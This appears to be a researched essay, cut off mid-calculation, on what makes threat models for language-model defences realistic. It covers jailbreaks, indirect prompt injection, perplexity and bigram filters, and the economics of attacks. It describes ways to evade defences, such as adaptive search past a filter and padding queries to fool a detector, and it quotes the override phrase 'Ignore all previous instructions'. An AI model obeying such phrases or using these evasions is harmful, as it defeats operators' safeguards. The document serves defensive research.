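# Realistic threat models for language model defences: constraints on user input and evidence about attackers

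## What a threat model is and what the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Companies that offer LLMs to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or with breaking into other people's computers, but some users get round the refusals. Researchers have developed a range of defences in response. To judge a defence, they need a threat model, which states what they are protecting, from whom, and what they assume the attacker wants, knows and can do. Whether a defence works can depend on these assumptions. For example, a filter may stop everyone who can only type into a chat window but fail to stop anyone who has their own copy of the model.

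Researchers often call their threat models realistic, but they disagree about what makes a threat model realistic. Some count an input as an attack only if it is similar enough to what ordinary users type. Others want evidence about what attackers have done. The disagreement is partly due to the term "threat model", which has at least three meanings in security.

### Attacks, filters and scores

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its safety training or filters should prevent. Jailbreaks vary widely. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, mention attacks that append gibberish to a forbidden request and others that try to persuade the model as a con artist would persuade a person.

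In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user or operator. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a page may also send the user's files to a stranger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), says this is possible because LLM applications pass data and instructions to the model through the same channel, so whoever controls the data can slip instructions into it. NIST calls this form indirect, and uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the overriding instructions. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

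An input filter is a separate check that runs before the model answers and blocks messages that look like attacks. Some filters use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A string of random word fragments has a higher perplexity than ordinary English. Every filter also blocks some innocent messages, and the share it blocks is its false positive rate. Designers need to report that rate alongside the attacks the filter stops, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking all messages, which would make the model unusable.

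Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks, or of target requests, that succeed under a stated test. Success was easy to check for image classifiers, which either mislabelled an image or didn't. For jailbreaks, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers mostly use another LLM, called a judge, to do this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe several problems with judges in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model, which makes a strong attack look weak. And a defence that uses the same judge to block every answer it labels harmful gets a perfect score by construction. A success rate therefore applies only to the model, list of requests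 and judge used in the test.

Success also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces). An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read replies, and gray-box access falls between the two. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, but says white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Against a perplexity filter, for example, an adaptive attacker discards every candidate that the filter would block and keeps searching among the rest.

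### Three meanings of one term

Among people who build software, a threat model is mostly the product of threat modelling, which means working out what can go wrong with a system and what to do about it. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces this to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, took from 2006 to 2014 to get the questions right, and they have spread widely. *What is threat modeling?*, by the fifteen practitioners behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto, including Shostack, uses almost the same four, but its last question is whether the team did a good enough job.

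US government guidance puts more emphasis on risk. NIST's glossary entry *threat modeling* defines it as a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a piece of data, an application or a system. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, apply that idea to selected data within a system, so that an organisation need not rely only on general best practice. (Their guide was still a draft in January 2025, when NIST said it planned to finish it.) By contrast, Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* separates threat modelling, which finds problems, from risk management, which involves weighing them and deciding on trade-offs and is often a job for other staff.

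Practitioners also disagree about whether a threat model should start with attackers. In a 2026 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, Shostack criticises a threat model that Anthropic's Claude wrote for a short piece of flawed web code. It began with assets at risk, then covered likely attackers. He calls it a bad threat model that rests on dated information and is just credible enough to convince a non-expert. He mostly objects to the list of assets, which mixes things an attacker might want, ways of getting in, and consequences, so a developer can't do much with it. He says little about the attackers except that modern practice starts from the four questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto includes a milder warning against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques.

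Other methods do start with the attacker. The beginner's guide from Shostack + Associates describes several, without marking them as recommended. One is PASTA, which it calls attacker-centric. Another, Persona non Grata, has the team write up a human attacker's motivation, skills and goals. A hybrid method from Carnegie Mellon University includes a step in which the team strikes out unlikely or unrealistic attackers, which requires some way of knowing which attackers those are. In Shostack's own scheme, outside evidence comes in after the modelling. Shostack suggests that a team can judge its work over the years by checking whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems.

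Cryptographers use the term more narrowly. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher's security must depend on the secrecy of its key, not its design, because the enemy may steal the design. This assumes the attacker knows everything except the key, and white-box and adaptive testing follow the same reasoning today.

A century later, researchers defined the network attacker precisely. Dolev and Yao (1983) wrote that public-key encryption usually works well against an eavesdropper who only taps the line, but that a badly designed protocol can still fall to an active saboteur who impersonates users or alters messages. The saboteur may even be a legitimate user of the network. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) describe one who starts his own exchanges to exploit the replies, and who might in this way read protected messages without cracking any cipher. In *The Logic of Authentication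 Protocols*, every message between honest parties passes through the adversary, who can read, alter or redirect it but can't decrypt anything without the right key or try any statistical attack on the encryption. Few real attackers have that much control over messages or are that limited in attacking encryption, but these assumptions let people reason exactly about whether a protocol is secure.

Internet engineers adopted much the same attacker. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, which advises people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) define a threat model as a description of an attacker's assumed capabilities: how much the attacker knows, how much computing power they have and how much of the system they control. The model identifies the threats that matter and explicitly rules others out of scope. Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker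 has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove, change or forge any packet without detection, but that the computers at the two ends have not been compromised. They leave out compromised computers because, they say, protecting against them is extraordinarily difficult. They don't claim that such attacks are rare. An exclusion from a threat model can therefore mark the limits of a defence without implying anything about what attackers do.

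Machine-learning researchers gave the term its third meaning, a set of permitted inputs. In the standard problem, the attacker takes an image that a program classifies correctly and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. For an image *x*, the permitted inputs are all images *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value *i*. As Rando and colleagues point out, classifying these inputs correctly is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because the program may still fail on inputs outside the set. They add that researchers knew the problem was a simplified stand-in for real attacks. But it allowed everyone to measure against the same standard.

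Language models have no agreed standard of this kind. In an attack on an image classifier, the changed image has to stay close to the original, because if the changes turn a cat into a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". A language model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the prompt, so an attacker's prompt doesn't have to resemble any original. Rando and colleagues report that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker type anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. This makes defences hard to compare and explains the appeal of a new constraint that fits text.

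(People in AI safety also use "threat model" more loosely, for a story of how an AI system could come to cause harm, sometimes with no human attacker in it.)

### Assumptions go out of date

In the talk *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, Gruss, a security researcher at Graz University of Technology, argues that a model more pessimistic than reality is safe to rely on only when there is no adversary, as in most sciences. An adversary can attack the system in a way the model does not cover.

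One of Gruss's examples concerns chips that shield a customer's whole virtual machine from the owner of the computer it runs on. Suppose the virtual machine checks six-digit login codes, and the checking program stops at the first wrong digit. An attacker who can watch the processor's steps learns how many digits were right, and can guess the code one digit at a time, in at most 60 attempts (ten for each digit) instead of 1,000,000. Gruss reports that vendors' replies include "not part of our threat model", but the attack still works. Gruss argues that people should ask what would be a problem rather than what they can expect, because what they can expect changes all the time.

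Evidence about attackers has changed the internet's threat model at least once. Documents that Edward Snowden released in 2013 showed intelligence agencies collecting internet traffic on a huge scale. In *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance*, Barnes, Schneier and colleagues (2015) built a threat model on published, verified attacks. They start from an idealised eavesdropper who can observe every packet at every hop, and they treat this as a lower bound because the real agencies had turned out to be more capable. They admit that before 2013, people outside network security would have put such assumptions "on the border of paranoia". Engineers already knew about most of the weaknesses that the agencies used, but they learned in 2013 that someone was exploiting them, and how widely.

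In February 2020, Rescorla wrote that protocol design practice had moved on a fair way since the 2003 guidelines. The first topic he listed was how to limit how long a compromise lasts. Spencer (2020) quoted his message in *Considerations for modern COMSEC protocol design*.

Gruss's point is awkward for everyone in the dispute over language models, because attackers can violate constraints drawn from normal text and can also abandon the methods recorded in past attacks.

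### The dispute, by way of a filter

Suppose a company screens messages to its chatbot with a filter that rejects unnatural text. It sets the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text gets through, as Boreiko and colleagues did for their filter. Their filter scores text by how common its pairs of neighbouring word fragments are. If honest users send a million messages a day that resemble the text used to set the threshold, the company's filter wrongly blocks about a thousand of them. It also blocks a request that ends in gibberish, but it lets through a jailbreak written in plausible prose. The company then adopts a threat model in which the attacker may send anything that passes the filter, and measures its other defences against that attacker.

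The argument for constraining user input doesn't depend on what attackers are like. A chatbot has to accept what normal users send, so any attack that looks like normal text will get in, regardless of who wrote it or why. The constraint blocks all other attacks, along with one in a thousand messages from honest users. It also gives researchers a common set of permitted inputs on which to compare attacks, as they had with images. On this view, asking for more than this constraint would require the defender to guess attackers' motives.

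Critics ask what evidence shows that attackers behave as the threat model assumes. Boreiko and colleagues consider a single message and a single reply, while a real attacker can spread a request over a long conversation or break it into innocent-looking questions. They also allow the attacker white-box access, which outsiders don't normally have to a commercial chatbot. It is also unclear whether people who attack chatbots use gibberish. Rando and colleagues observe that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated search does, and many successful attacks rely on personas, conversation and persuasion. If attackers already write in prose, the filter performs well against attacks from research papers but does little to protect the company.

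To some extent the two sides use "threat model" to mean different things. The first side means a set of permitted inputs, which it wants well defined. The second means something closer to Shostack's question about what can go wrong with a system that people use. Rando and colleagues accept both real-world security and scientific understanding as aims, and ask researchers to state which they are pursuing. A paper with a purely scientific aim can use any constraint that is precise and instructive. If it also calls the constraint realistic, that description needs further justification, and how much it needs depends on which of three claims "realistic" is used to make.

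The weakest claim is that the attack is possible in the deployed system. An experiment can establish this if researchers run it on the system itself or a close copy, with the filters and access limits a real attacker would meet. A white-box attack on a model whose weights anyone can download shows what is possible against that model. Showing that the same attack works on a commercial service requires another test, and since companies update their services without notice, the result may hold for only a few weeks. The argument from normal text applies to this claim. Where the filter is in place, an attack that it rejects isn't possible, so the threat model is right to leave that attack out.

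"Realistic" can also mean that attackers attempt the attack in practice. Showing this requires behavioural evidence, meaning data on what real attackers have done, such as logs from deployed systems, incident reports and tools in circulation. No experiment on a model can show it. Behavioural evidence is better at showing that an attack occurs than that it doesn't. Mass surveillance, for example, was under way before 2013, although the public record held little about it.

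The claim that a successful attack would cause harm requires evidence about consequences, including whether the answer gave the attacker anything that a search engine wouldn't have and whether anyone acted on it. A judge's verdict is poor evidence for this claim. Rando and colleagues note that even people struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would yield a working design if they lack the expertise. Prompt injection is easier to assess because the planted instruction is often to do something specific, such as send an email, and an investigator can check whether the email went out.

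One of the three claims can be true of an attack while another is false. A gibberish suffix might work against a chatbot but never appear in its logs, because easier methods exist. Thousands of people might try a role-play prompt that yields nothing they couldn't have found in a library. The 99.9% figure is evidence only about what is possible, because Boreiko and colleagues measured it on ordinary text, which contains no information about who attacks a chatbot or what happens when they succeed.

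## Arguments over what a threat model must be justified by

Researchers argued about realism in attacks on images before they argued about it in attacks on text. By 2018, dozens of papers had proposed ways to protect image classifiers, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty of them played by the same rules. The attacker receives an image *x* with the correct label *y*, picked at random from the data, and may add a small change *δ* to it. The best attack is

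*δ\** = arg max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *L* measures how badly the classifier does, ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest change the rules allow. (The limit of 8/255 per pixel value is one choice of *ε*.) A defence scores well if the classifier still gets most of the changed images right.

Gilmer and colleagues accepted this as mathematics but objected to calling it security. Many of the papers presented small changes as a danger to deployed systems, but they hardly ever described anyone who would attack a system this way.

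### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what their situation lets them submit.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable | A given input, with changes that no human can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given input, with any changes that leave its content recognisable | A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
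| Non-suspicious | Any input that looks real to a human | A banned visitor passing face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained | Any input that carries a certain payload | A spammer whose email has to deliver an advertisement |
| Unconstrained | Anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The pirate has no reason to keep the changes to the video small. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, and they will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border if they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attack would work only if nobody could see the change, and they didn't find a compelling example. A less visible change often helps the attacker, who may go undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change will settle for a visible one.

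Papers often motivated the small-change rules with the example of a stop sign that an attacker subtly alters to make self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. A blog post gave the hypothetical example of a licence plate subtly altered to fool traffic cameras. People can review those photographs, so a driver would do better to use a spray or mud that also defeats a human reviewer.

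They concluded from this that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons must give at least one sufficiently motivating example of a situation where those rules apply. They preferred examples from real systems and praised a spam filter built to resist the deliberate misspellings that spammers were using at the time.

This standard is fairly easy to meet. Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches and don't ask anyone to count attacks. One good example shows that the rules fit some plausible attacker, but not how common that attacker is. Their failure to find an example for the indistinguishable class is even weaker evidence, and they acknowledge that a realistic one may still be found.

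### Who would be suspicious?

The non-suspicious class assumes that a human is watching, so a rule that attacks on a chatbot must look like normal input seems to belong there only if someone is monitoring the input. Gilmer and colleagues reclassify an attack on face-recognition cameras as unconstrained if no guards stand by the cameras. They treat voice assistants in the same way. An attacker might hide a command in a television advertisement so that people in the room don't notice it, but the disguise achieves little if the device then confirms the order aloud.

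In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so nobody else is reading the text who might become suspicious. The attack is at most content-constrained, because the message has to get an answer to a particular question. If the company has installed a filter against unnatural text, that adds a constraint, but the filter computes a score that differs from a person's judgement of what is natural. For example, a pasted error log looks ordinary to a programmer but may be scored as very improbable.

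So the constraint has to be justified by the filter. The perplexity threat model of Boreiko and colleagues fits a system with a filter like theirs. Without such a filter, a jailbreaker has no need to sound natural, and what normal input looks like is no reason to exclude gibberish from the threat model.

Staff who review conversations afterwards are more like the guards, but they mainly limit how often an attacker can try. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about social networks, which might ban someone the first time they try to upload a forbidden picture, and conclude that it may be reasonable to assume an attacker can make only a few queries. A chatbot company that bans accounts could use the same argument to justify assuming a limit on the number of attempts, but not on the style of the messages.

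Prompt injection is different because the user is usually the victim. A planted instruction has to look innocent if the user will read the email that contains it, but not if it is in a part of a web page that only the assistant reads. The same assistant can therefore face a non-suspicious attacker in one task and a content-constrained one in the next.

### In defence of artificial problems

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped to invent the small-change game. He and two colleagues meant it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. He still thought research on small changes could be useful basic science. In 2019 the machine-learning researcher Catherine Olsson distinguished more generally between unsolved research problems and real-world threat models. Olsson thought specialists usually know which of the two they are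 looking at, but journalists and policymakers often don't.

Researchers who call a problem a research problem don't have to point to a real attacker, but they do need some other justification. Usually they argue that the problem is a necessary test of a defence, even if not a sufficient one. Let *S* be the set of inputs that researchers study, and *A* the larger set available to an attacker.

With images, the rest of *A* mattered a great deal. The best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits had survived many attacks limited to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, and left the digit readable. The defence failed every time. They also drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, which required no information about the model and produced an error within six tries half the time.

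Defences against small changes also often make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that adds ordinary errors makes this attack easier. Goodfellow dissented from this part of the paper. He argued that security depends on whether attackers can easily find an error and exploit it repeatedly, and that ordinary test images may not resemble what a deployed system receives. He thought it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

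How often attackers are present then decides whether the defence is worth having. Suppose a defence costs *a* percentage points of accuracy on normal inputs and gains *b* points on attacks. If all mistakes are equally bad, it pays when the share *q* of inputs that are attacks satisfies

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

One defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss breaks even in overall accuracy when 7.1% of inputs are attacks. Measurements by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, allow the same calculation for the standard defence, which trains the classifier on attacked images. This training cut accuracy on normal images from 93.07% to 82.60% and raised accuracy under a white-box attack from 2.25% to 51.59%. Attacks would therefore have to make up a large share of inputs, at least 17.5%, for the defence to raise overall accuracy.

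The calculation gives a different result for a chatbot filter, because missing an attack and blocking a normal message aren't equally bad. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of normal messages and stops half of all attacks, and the company considers one successful attack as bad as a hundred wrongly blocked messages. The filter is then worth using if more than about one message in 50,000 is an attack. This condition is much easier to meet, but the company still has to know roughly how many attacks it gets and whether the filter stops half of them, and it can't learn either from a set of permitted inputs.

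Rando and colleagues extend the case for artificial problems to language models, where attackers can usually type anything and researchers have no agreed *S*. It is also unclear which successful attacks should count. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful text back, but has revealed no new weakness. They say that existing defences are ad hoc and that nobody can analyse their security formally. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on small, exact problems, they have little hope with vague ones. They also report opposing views from researchers who think the field has become messier simply because it now deals with real security, and from others who think a stack of imperfect defences might be good enough.

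This is a good argument for studying some exactly defined subproblem, but not for choosing natural text in particular, since a cap on message length or on the number of attempts would also be exact. The small-change problem was exact too, yet it remained unsolved after a decade, and the best partial solutions didn't carry over to other kinds of attack. A researcher who adopts an input constraint for scientific reasons should at least check occasionally whether a defence that does well inside the constraint also does better outside it.

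### Assuming a strong attacker

Researchers can avoid the question of what attackers do by assuming the worst possible attack. Kerckhoffs's rule for ciphers has this form, and image researchers learned to respect it after published defences were attacked properly and proved weaker than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 such defences, all retested by other researchers. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who did some of that work, wrote that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially".

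The order of play explains why so many defences failed. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples and learn to recognise them, but if the defender commits first, the attacker can search for whatever the defence misses. Gilmer and colleagues note that many papers didn't specify the order, and think that clearer rules might have prevented some of the failures. A chatbot company faces both orders, since it can update its filter after seeing this week's jailbreaks and attackers can then target the updated filter. A company that knew how quickly attackers adapt could plan for that speed, whereas assuming a strong attacker means planning as if they adapt at once.

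Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that language model defences should be designed against such attackers. Attacks take few resources, and bloggers maintain lists of working jailbreaks. Defences take many and don't generalise well to other attacks. They report that for 22 months the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to override a developer's standing instructions to OpenAI's leading models. They compare the problem to that of programming languages that let a program write outside its own area of memory. After decades of patches, the reliable remedies there are to switch to a safer language or to prove the code correct.

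The comparison supports better design, but it doesn't show that defenders should assume an attacker has the model's weights. Someone who types four words has no special access, and if attacks that simple work, a defender can learn a lot from testing against weak attackers first. Williams-King and colleagues also cite Carlini as saying that researchers may have made the image problem "too difficult to solve" by giving attackers white-box access.

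The argument for defending against an attack without knowing how often it occurs is stronger when a single failure would be catastrophic. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA has spent about $30 million a year on a single 400,000-line program to reduce that to 0.01 per 1,000. It doesn't need to know how often a given bug would occur, because even one occurrence would be unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but it is much harder to apply to harms as minor as a rude poem.

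### Does a strong attacker ask too much of defences?

Eykholt and colleagues think that generous assumptions about attackers' abilities have held back research on defences. They say reviewers expect a defence to protect a model in isolation against an attacker who knows how the defence works and can query it without limit. In practice, this means a defence has to be nearly perfect, while attacks are held to a lower standard. At two large security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on attacks of this kind and four on defences.

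One attack paper is about a hospital that uses a model to detect staff viewing records they have no legitimate reason to see. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who hides one improper request among many innocent ones. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would obtain the detection model, which the IT department presumably runs. The attacker also needs to know which records other staff have requested. Thirty percent of a week's requests is about 24,700, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would come across about 140 in that time. An attacker with enough access to do all this could probably bypass the model altogether.

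Eykholt and colleagues also tested adding a detector that monitors queries. Most attacks on image classifiers submit many slightly different versions of one picture, so the detector stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when two are nearly identical. With a classifier already trained to resist attacks, the detector caught the white-box attack in 93 of 100 trials and a black-box attack in 87. It raised no false alarms on three collections of normal data, the largest of which had 117,577 photographs of landmarks.

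An attacker who suspects a detector can hide the real queries among harmless ones. With 35 harmless rounds after each real one, the white-box attack succeeded in 25 of 100 trials instead of 7, and Eykholt and colleagues report that it nearly always succeeded with more harmless rounds in between. They argue that this takes the attacker time and money, and that one wrong guess about the detector's memory sets off the alarm. They concede that monitoring does not stop an attacker who builds a copy of the model and practises on it.

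Attackers can practise on a copy more easily with language models, because anyone can download the weights of some very capable ones and search for attacks on them. The false-alarm result also may not carry over to chatbots, because people often reword a question and send it again, while a collection of landmark photographs contains few near-duplicates. A company would have to test the detector on real conversations to find out how many innocent users it flags.

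Still, Eykholt and colleagues are right that "strong attacker" combines several assumptions. Two of them are what the attacker knows about the defence and how many times the attacker can try without getting caught. A company can follow Kerckhoffs and assume that its filter's design will leak, while still counting on being able to ban an account after twenty suspicious messages. Gilmer and colleagues quote a similar compromise from earlier work by Huang and others, who wanted designers to rely on as few secrets as possible but warned that assuming an all-knowing attacker makes the model too pessimistic.

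### Claims that no observation can refute

It is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that a chatbot must resist gibberish suffixes to be secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that the difficulty is logical. To refute the claim that a protection is necessary, a critic would have to find a system that lacks it and will never come to harm, but nobody can observe that a system will never come to harm. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary, because someone could still guess the password tomorrow.

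One protected system that comes to harm is enough to refute the claim that a protection is sufficient. Evidence can therefore add protections to the list but never remove one. Herley gives the example of advice to use a different password for every account. For someone with 100 accounts and fairly strong random passwords, that means memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of π.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the same philosophy of science and proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. Attacks on published defences already provide counterexamples to claims that a defence is sufficient, but no counterexample can do the same for claims that a defence is necessary.

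The argument also applies to the assumptions inside a threat model. Herley distinguishes assumptions about what an attacker can't do from assumptions about what an attacker can do. A successful attack will expose a mistake of the first kind, but nothing will ever expose a mistake of the second. The assumption that unnatural text can't get past a filter does well by this test, because one gibberish message that gets through would refute it. The white-box access that researchers often assume alongside it does worse, because a company's records would look the same whether no attacker will ever obtain its weights or one simply hasn't yet.

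If "secure" means that no attack in *A* can succeed, then by definition a defence must pass a constrained test to be secure. But users of a system that fails the test may be no worse off, because attackers may never try the inputs that break it.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a protection should make a visible difference. A company might claim that over the next six months, accounts with the filter will produce fewer harmful answers than similar accounts without it. If the two groups do not differ, the claim is wrong. Herley admits that such tests are difficult. A backup defence shows no benefit until the main one fails, and attackers may have found something easier to do. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a company might need to watch millions of users for several years to see any effect.

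Some claims about language models can be falsified. For example, anyone with access to a model can test whether a certain suffix makes it answer a forbidden question, and the test may take only a few hours. Herley's argument concerns claims about what will happen to a system in use, and it does not show that unfalsifiable claims are false. A company would also be making a mistake if it ignored gibberish suffixes because nobody could prove them dangerous.

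### Feasible attacks that nobody runs

If attackers used every method open to them, far more people would come to harm. About 20% of users were said to choose a pet's name or a significant date as their password, and nothing like 20% of users lose their accounts. Florêncio and Herley set out to explain the gap in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They model a crowd of attackers who want money and don't know their victims. An attacker who tries one method on many users can expect to make

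*U* = (1 − *s*) · Σ *pᵢGᵢ* − *C*,

where *pᵢ* is the chance that user *i* falls for it, *Gᵢ* is what that user is worth to the attacker, *s* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and *C* is the total cost. If *U* is negative, the attack isn't worth running, even though some users would be easy prey. Knowing a dog's name may open the odd bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts are worth. Careless users are safe as long as there are too few of them to pay for the campaign.

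It can be hard for attackers to choose better targets. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers an attacker who can make money from one user in 10,000 and needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. This attacker has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable users as among the rest. Herley adds that with two billion people online and perhaps two million attackers, most users can't have a determined attacker of their own.

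Much of this carries over to prompt injection for profit. Suppose a criminal emails a planted instruction to a million people. If 1% of them have an assistant that reads and acts on their mail, and the instruction works on 5% of those assistants, there are 500 victims. If banks then stop 80% of the payments and the rest bring in $20 each, the criminal makes $2,000. A campaign that costs $3,000 won't happen, even though a researcher could demonstrate the attack. It might well happen a year later, when more people have such assistants.

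Jailbreaks fit Florêncio and Herley's model badly. A jailbreaker has no victims to find, and anyone can copy a working prompt for free once someone publishes it. Many people also jailbreak for fun, a motive they explicitly exclude from the model, along with revenge, fame and attacks on one chosen person. Gilmer and colleagues found people on Twitter fooling an app that recognises hot dogs, in one case with a dachshund in a hot dog costume, though there was no money to be made. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about their work, advises anyone protecting a model to worry about crowds of internet trolls trying silly things before worrying about sophisticated experts.

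Jailbreakers, like phishers, tend to choose the easiest method that works. This would explain a shortage of gibberish in a company's logs if ordinary prose is enough, just as blurring and cropping were enough for the phishers in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. But if the company gets better at refusing persuasive prose, gibberish may become the easiest method left, and the company couldn't have predicted that change from last year's logs.

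Language models can also change the cost of attacks. Herley classed scams that need a long personal conversation with each victim as impossible to scale, because a person had to do the talking. A model can now hold that conversation, so a conclusion based on the cost of labour in 2014 needs rechecking.

Herley accepts that defending against all possible attacks is appropriate when the stakes are high enough, and he did not intend his economic argument to cover every case. The stakes are that high for an AI company worried about a single user getting help with a biological weapon. The company cannot infer from attackers' average profit whether such a user exists.

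## A constraint drawn from normal text: the perplexity threat model

Boreiko and colleagues leave attackers' profits and motives out of their threat model. A company can use their count of neighbouring word fragments as a filter, and researchers can use it as a rule for comparing attacks. The filter is the older idea, and its history shows which problems Boreiko and colleagues were trying to fix.

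### Perplexity filters in 2023

By 2023, researchers had programs that could generate jailbreaks automatically. These jailbreaks usually contained gibberish, and two groups tried to detect it by measuring its perplexity.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. LLMs read text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. For a prompt of *t* tokens, the perplexity is

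PPL = exp(−(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the next token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a random draw from 1,000 equally likely tokens.

Alon and Kamfonas compared 1,407 machine-generated attacks with about 175,000 normal prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some normal prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, particularly ones with code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. Machine-generated attacks are long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on length as well as perplexity, which removed most of the false alarms. On test data it caught 355 machine-generated attacks and missed four. It also missed all 23 jailbreaks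 written by people.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured perplexity ten tokens at a time so that a long ordinary message couldn't dilute a short stretch of gibberish. They set the threshold at the highest score in a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so a harmful request set off the filter only if an attacker had added text to it. The filter stopped essentially every machine-generated attack they tried on five models. It also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, and they called losing one in ten "untenable". They suggested a service could send flagged messages to other checks instead of discarding them.

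Jain and colleagues proposed limiting how much computation attackers can use, because the automated attacks of 2023 needed 100,000 to a million times as much as attacks on images. They didn't think that requiring attacks to look natural was a sensible limit, since nobody checks an LLM's inputs by eye.

Jain and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker tries to keep perplexity low. The attack soon worked no better than the request alone, because the search programs couldn't find text that both passed the filter and jailbroke the model. They left open whether better search programs could find such text.

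### Counting pairs of tokens

Jonas Geiping worked on both that paper and Boreiko's. The newer filter keeps the short window but replaces the language model with a table of counts from a trillion tokens of text.

Let *C*(*a*) be the number of times that token *a* occurs in the text, and *C*(*ab*) the number of times that *b* comes directly after it. Two neighbouring tokens are called a bigram, and the probability of *b* after *a* is

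*P*(*b* | *a*) = *C*(*ab*) / *C*(*a*).

If *b* never follows *a* in the text, this probability is zero and the perplexity is infinite. A single unusual surname could then get a message rejected. Boreiko and colleagues therefore smooth the counts, so that unseen bigrams get a small probability instead of none. The simplest kind of smoothing adds one to the count of every possible bigram:

*P*(*b* | *a*) = (*C*(*ab*) + 1) / (*C*(*a*) + *V*),

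where *V* is the number of different tokens, typically tens of thousands. Suppose *a* occurs a billion times. A token that follows it a million times gets a probability of about 1/1,000, and a token that never follows it gets about 1/1,000,000,000.

The filter moves along the message eight tokens at a time. Eight tokens contain seven bigrams, and the perplexity of the window is

PPL(*w*₁ … *w*₈) = (∏ 1/*P*(*wᵢ* | *wᵢ*₋₁))^(1/7), with *i* running from 2 to 8.

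Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold at 38,276, which lets 99.9% of windows of natural text pass. A message fails if any of its windows scores higher.

The two invented probabilities above show how this works. A window of seven common bigrams has a perplexity of 1,000. If one of the seven is unseen, the perplexity is

(1,000⁶ × 1,000,000,000)^(1/7) ≈ 7,200,

and the window passes. With two unseen bigrams it is

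(1,000⁵ × 1,000,000,000²)^(1/7) ≈ 51,800,

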